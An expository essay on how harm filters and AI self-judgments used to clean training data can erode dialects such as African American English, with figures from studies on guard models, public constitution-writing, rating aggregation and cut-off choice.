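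Bai and colleagues argue that written principles are more transparent than human feedback, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a work of legal scholarship, also treats the readable document as one of the main differences between the two methods. But a readable principle can still be ambiguous. Under one of the original principles, the feedback model chooses the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. Readers can see that politeness counts, but they can't tell whose idea of politeness the model applies.

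Leading developers now publish such documents. Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in full in January 2026, under terms that let anyone use it for any purpose. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. The constitution relies more on principles than on rigid rules, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on help with biological weapons. OpenAI's similar document, the Model Spec, combines background values with explicit rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Outsiders can criticise both documents, but they still have to test a model to find out how it applies them to a joke or a line of dialect.

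### How a small skew grows

Suppose a model writes 10,000 harmless texts, 1,000 of them in a dialect, and then filters them for harm. It wrongly removes 10% of the dialect texts, leaving 900, and 5% of the others, leaving 8,550. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 9.5%.

A single round does little damage. But if the developer trains the next model on the surviving texts, has it write 10,000 more and filters them in the same way, the loss repeats. Each round multiplies the ratio of dialect texts to other texts by the same factor:

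ratio after n rounds = (1,000 / 9,000) × (0.90 / 0.95)^n

After five rounds the ratio is about 0.085, which is a share of 7.8%. After 20 rounds the share is 3.6%. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every text is harmless, so each removal is a mistake.
- Each new model writes the dialect exactly as often as its training texts did.
- The filter's error rates stay the same, although the model doing the filtering also changes.
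- Nobody adds new text written by people.

The last assumption matters most. If half of each training set were new, unfiltered human text with 10% dialect, the dialect's share would settle at about 9.5%. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, because models tend to continue AAE in standard English, which would speed up the decline. The example's error rates are also mild. With the false-flag rates of Sap and colleagues' first classifier, 46.3% for AAE tweets and 9.0% for White-aligned ones, the share would fall to 6.2% after one round and 0.8% after five.

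No experiment has followed a dialect through five such rounds. The calculation shows what a skew would do if it were repeated. A developer can check for a skew by measuring the share of text in the dialect before and after each round.

### Losses that researchers have measured

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several ways of making language models less toxic. They gave the models openings that used different dialects or mentioned different groups, and measured the quality of the continuations. Detoxified models did worse, especially on African American English and on text that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues traced this to the toxicity datasets, in which such language happens to occur alongside toxic labels. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxified models covered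 the dialects of marginalised groups less well. Both studies concern older models and filters that learned from human labels, so they suggest a risk in using self-judgments as a filter but don't measure it directly.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections of text that developers use for pre-training. The dialect, which the paper calls African American Language, made up at most 0.18% of the documents in any collection, and 0.007% in one widely used collection.

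One of these collections, C4, is available with and without a filter that drops every document containing a term from a block list, which includes "sex" and "tied up". Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, the filter removed 37% of the documents that a classifier had identified as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. Google also used C4 to train T5, the model that agreed best with Perspective API in the self-diagnosis test. So T5 learned what counts as toxic language partly from text that had already been filtered.

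Developers have largely replaced crude word lists with trained filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of these filters, including language models that rate each text. Thirteen scored African American Language lower than the English associated with White Americans, so they would be more likely to remove it.

These figures probably overstate the loss of genuine dialect. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents that the classifier had picked out and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. They found such features in only 23% of the documents for which the classifier was at least 90% sure. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a filter may be right to remove. The comparison of the 16 filters may have the same problem, because it used documents from another collection with classifier scores of 80% or more. But the block list also made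 all 17 grammatical features of the dialect less common among the C4 documents, which is hard to explain by the removal of lists of names.

The filter also did some good. The native speakers judged 28.9% of the dialect texts that passed the block list inappropriate for a model to write and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes, and both rates were higher before filtering. But the three speakers agreed on whether a text reinforced a stereotype no more often than chance (κ = −0.02). If a developer asks one native speaker to decide what the filter should remove, two others might well disagree.

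### Attacks that the judge doesn't see

A filter can also fail a group by letting abuse through. Sabadin and colleagues, who work partly at a moderation company, measured both errors in 11 languages. The harmless texts in their test resemble hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The hateful texts contain no slurs or swear words. The table shows results for two guard models, Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

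| Model and language | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| PolyGuard, Hindi in Latin letters | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models wrongly flag Hindi posts least often, but they also miss far more of the abuse in Hindi, so false flags alone don't show which speakers the models treat best. Both models are meant to screen requests to a chatbot, not social media posts, and a filter built for such posts might do better. The pattern still matters for self-judgment, because a model that fails to recognise an attack may write one and then approve it. If that model is used to filter training data, it will leave in similar attacks for the next model to learn from.

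The dialect of a request can also matter. Haq and Saldías found that two open models produced more negative, less sanitised text when the request was in African American English or Singapore English, particularly on politics and religion. They used only one invented sentence for each dialect, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

### A written policy or a bare adjective

Asking a model whether a text is "toxic" leaves the definition to the model. The original critique instruction in Constitutional AI did much the same by asking for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". A policy can be more specific. For example, the rule "Remove swearing only when it insults a person or group" gives a clear answer about "I saw his ass yesterday", and people who disagree with the answer know which rule to dispute.

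The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often failed to follow unusual policies. Before running the filter, a developer should therefore write down the correct verdicts for a few dozen test texts, including some texts on which the policy differs from common practice.

### Whose judgments govern

No policy covers every text, and somebody has to decide what the policy should say. The possible rules give quite different results. The table shows three invented texts and the share of each group that objects to them.

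| Who objects | Dialogue in AAE | Joke about a religion | Story full of swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| The group the text is about | No such group | 65% | No such group |
| The most sensitive group | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| AAE speakers | 10% | 30% | 25% |

A filter that follows the majority of all readers removes only the dialogue, while one that follows the group a text is about removes only the joke. A filter that follows the most sensitive group removes all three texts. The same choice determines whether a filter keeps "I saw his ass yesterday". Dialogue in African American English is safe from removal only if the developer gives weight to the people who speak that way, as well as to those who might take offence.

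Following the targeted group is the most defensible default for abuse, but it offers no guidance on swearing or dialect. Following the most sensitive group becomes unworkable as the number of groups grows, partly because of chance. Suppose there are ten groups, and exactly 45% of each would object to a text, so no group has a majority against it. If 100 raters are sampled from each group, there is still about a three in four chance that most of the raters from at least one group will object, and the filter will remove the text.

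Letting users choose the definition of harm avoids imposing one on everybody. This works for a filter on finished replies, where each person can have different settings, but not for training data or rewards, because everyone then uses the same trained model. User choice also protects only the user. Someone can switch the filter off to write abuse about a neighbour who never consented to it. In jury learning, by contrast, the developer chooses the judges.

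### Asking a sample of the public

Another option is to have the public help write the policy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans considered which risks from AI matter most. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", which meant that it would consider the results and respond to them, but it didn't promise to adopt them.

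*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further by training a model on principles drawn from public input. This model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, so public input needn't make a model less capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the baseline model refused. But the bias test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes, not whether its verdicts on offensive text moved closer to those of the people who took part. A natural next step would be to compare the model's verdicts with theirs directly.

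OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave with the company's Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. This gave respondents real influence, though OpenAI wrote the first draft and chose which changes to accept.

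A sample of 1,000 is also small once it is divided into groups. A group that makes up 10% of the public would have about 100 people, enough for a rough estimate of its view, but one that makes up 1% would have only about ten. A worldwide sample of this size would include too few people from most countries to reveal much about their views. A developer who cares about the views of people who speak a particular dialect has to deliberately recruit more of them.

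### Keeping or combining the public's ratings

People can also influence a model by rating its replies, and someone must then decide how to combine the ratings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies about gender from a language model without safety training. Each person rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity, which produced 27,375 ratings.

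People gave different ratings to the same reply in about 85% of cases. Men rated replies an estimated 18% less toxic than women did, while race and politics made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. A model wrote these replies, so the result usefully supplements the evidence from social media posts, where racial and political differences are easier to find. However, the study covers only one topic, and each reply had only about three raters.

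Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They varied how they handled disagreement in the ratings and measured how much less toxic each model's output became.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
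| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more views makes a model safer. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because averaging also erases the disagreement and worked about as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done worse because three people using a five-point scale often have no majority. Using only unanimous replies discards about 85% of the data, which alone could explain its poor result.

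How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority. The main comparison of Black and White raters was about emotional awareness, so it doesn't show how training on their toxicity ratings would affect a model.

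GPT-4o mini scored all the output, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. A model can therefore look less toxic because it moved closer to GPT-4o mini's standard. Researchers would have to ask women, or members of any other group, to learn whether the new models suit them better than the old ones.

### Cut-offs, human review and reports

A cut-off should depend on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If p is the probability that a text is harmful by the chosen standard, the filter should remove it when

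p > R / (R + K)

where R is the cost of removing a harmless text and K is the cost of keeping a harmful one. If the two costs are equal, the cut-off is 0.5. If keeping a harmful text is four times as bad, it is 0.2. The formula works only when a score of 0.2 really means that about one text in five is harmful, and a developer has to check this separately for each dialect. Costs also differ between uses. A reply wrongly withheld from a user is an annoyance that the user can report. A text wrongly dropped from the training data annoys nobody, but thousands of such mistakes in one dialect can change how the next model writes.

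Texts that score near the cut-off are good candidates for human review. If 3% of 10,000 replies score within 0.1 of it, reviewers have 300 to read. This catches cases where the model is unsure, but not cases where it is confidently wrong. For example, harmless dialogue in African American English that the model scores at 0.9 will never reach a reviewer. Reviewers should therefore also see random samples of both removed and kept texts, with extra texts from dialects and languages that the model rarely writes. More than one speaker of the dialect or language should review each of these extra texts.

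The developer should report both error rates for each group. Sabadin and colleagues explain why the size of the test matters. If a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten dialects, and the developer tests 100 texts in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. The developer needs about 200 texts per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting one dialect with an error rate ten points higher than the rest, and about 800 if the difference is five points. These numbers apply separately to harmless and harmful texts.

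### Threats, weapons and other clear dangers

A developer might argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for serious harms. People disagree about swearing and jokes, but nearly everyone objects to a credible threat or bomb-making instructions. If so, whose judgment a filter follows hardly matters for such text, and the problem is limited to contested speech.

PluriHarms, in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, partly tests this objection. To test the raters, Li and colleagues added three plainly harmful requests, such as one about destroying skyscrapers with a car bomb, and three plainly harmless ones. The harmful requests averaged 92 out of 100 and the harmless ones 7. Raters' individual averages for the harmful requests seem to have varied by only about 14 points, judging by the published margin of error. Almost any cut-off near the middle of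 the scale would therefore sort these requests correctly for nearly everyone. The objection holds for such cases, although the researchers chose them because they were clear.

The filter fails if a developer uses it to exempt a whole subject. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from harmless to dangerous. The firearms series starts with a question about how to buy a gun legally, moves through one about whether private sales are really untraceable, and ends with a request for a smuggling guide. Disagreement was greatest for requests from the middle of these scales up to fairly high levels of harm. One of the most divisive requests asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm cases. A nurse or a worried parent could have good reasons to ask this, but someone at risk could ask it too.

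Groups also differed on serious subjects. Race, politics and sexual orientation affected how much a person's rating rose when there was a risk to children, and race also affected how much it rose for crime and self-harm. Each effect was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is about one point on a 100-point scale.

Existing filters handle this middle range badly. The scores from WildGuard, a guard model, differed from individual people's ratings by an average of 36 points when Li and colleagues used its probabilities, and by 40 when they used its yes-or-no verdicts. Random guesses were off by 39. The benchmark is weighted towards difficult requests, so WildGuard would do much better on ordinary traffic. A developer could reasonably let a model's own verdict block the car bomb request, after checking that the model recognises such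 requests in every language it serves. The developer could then reserve human raters for questions like the one about self-harm.
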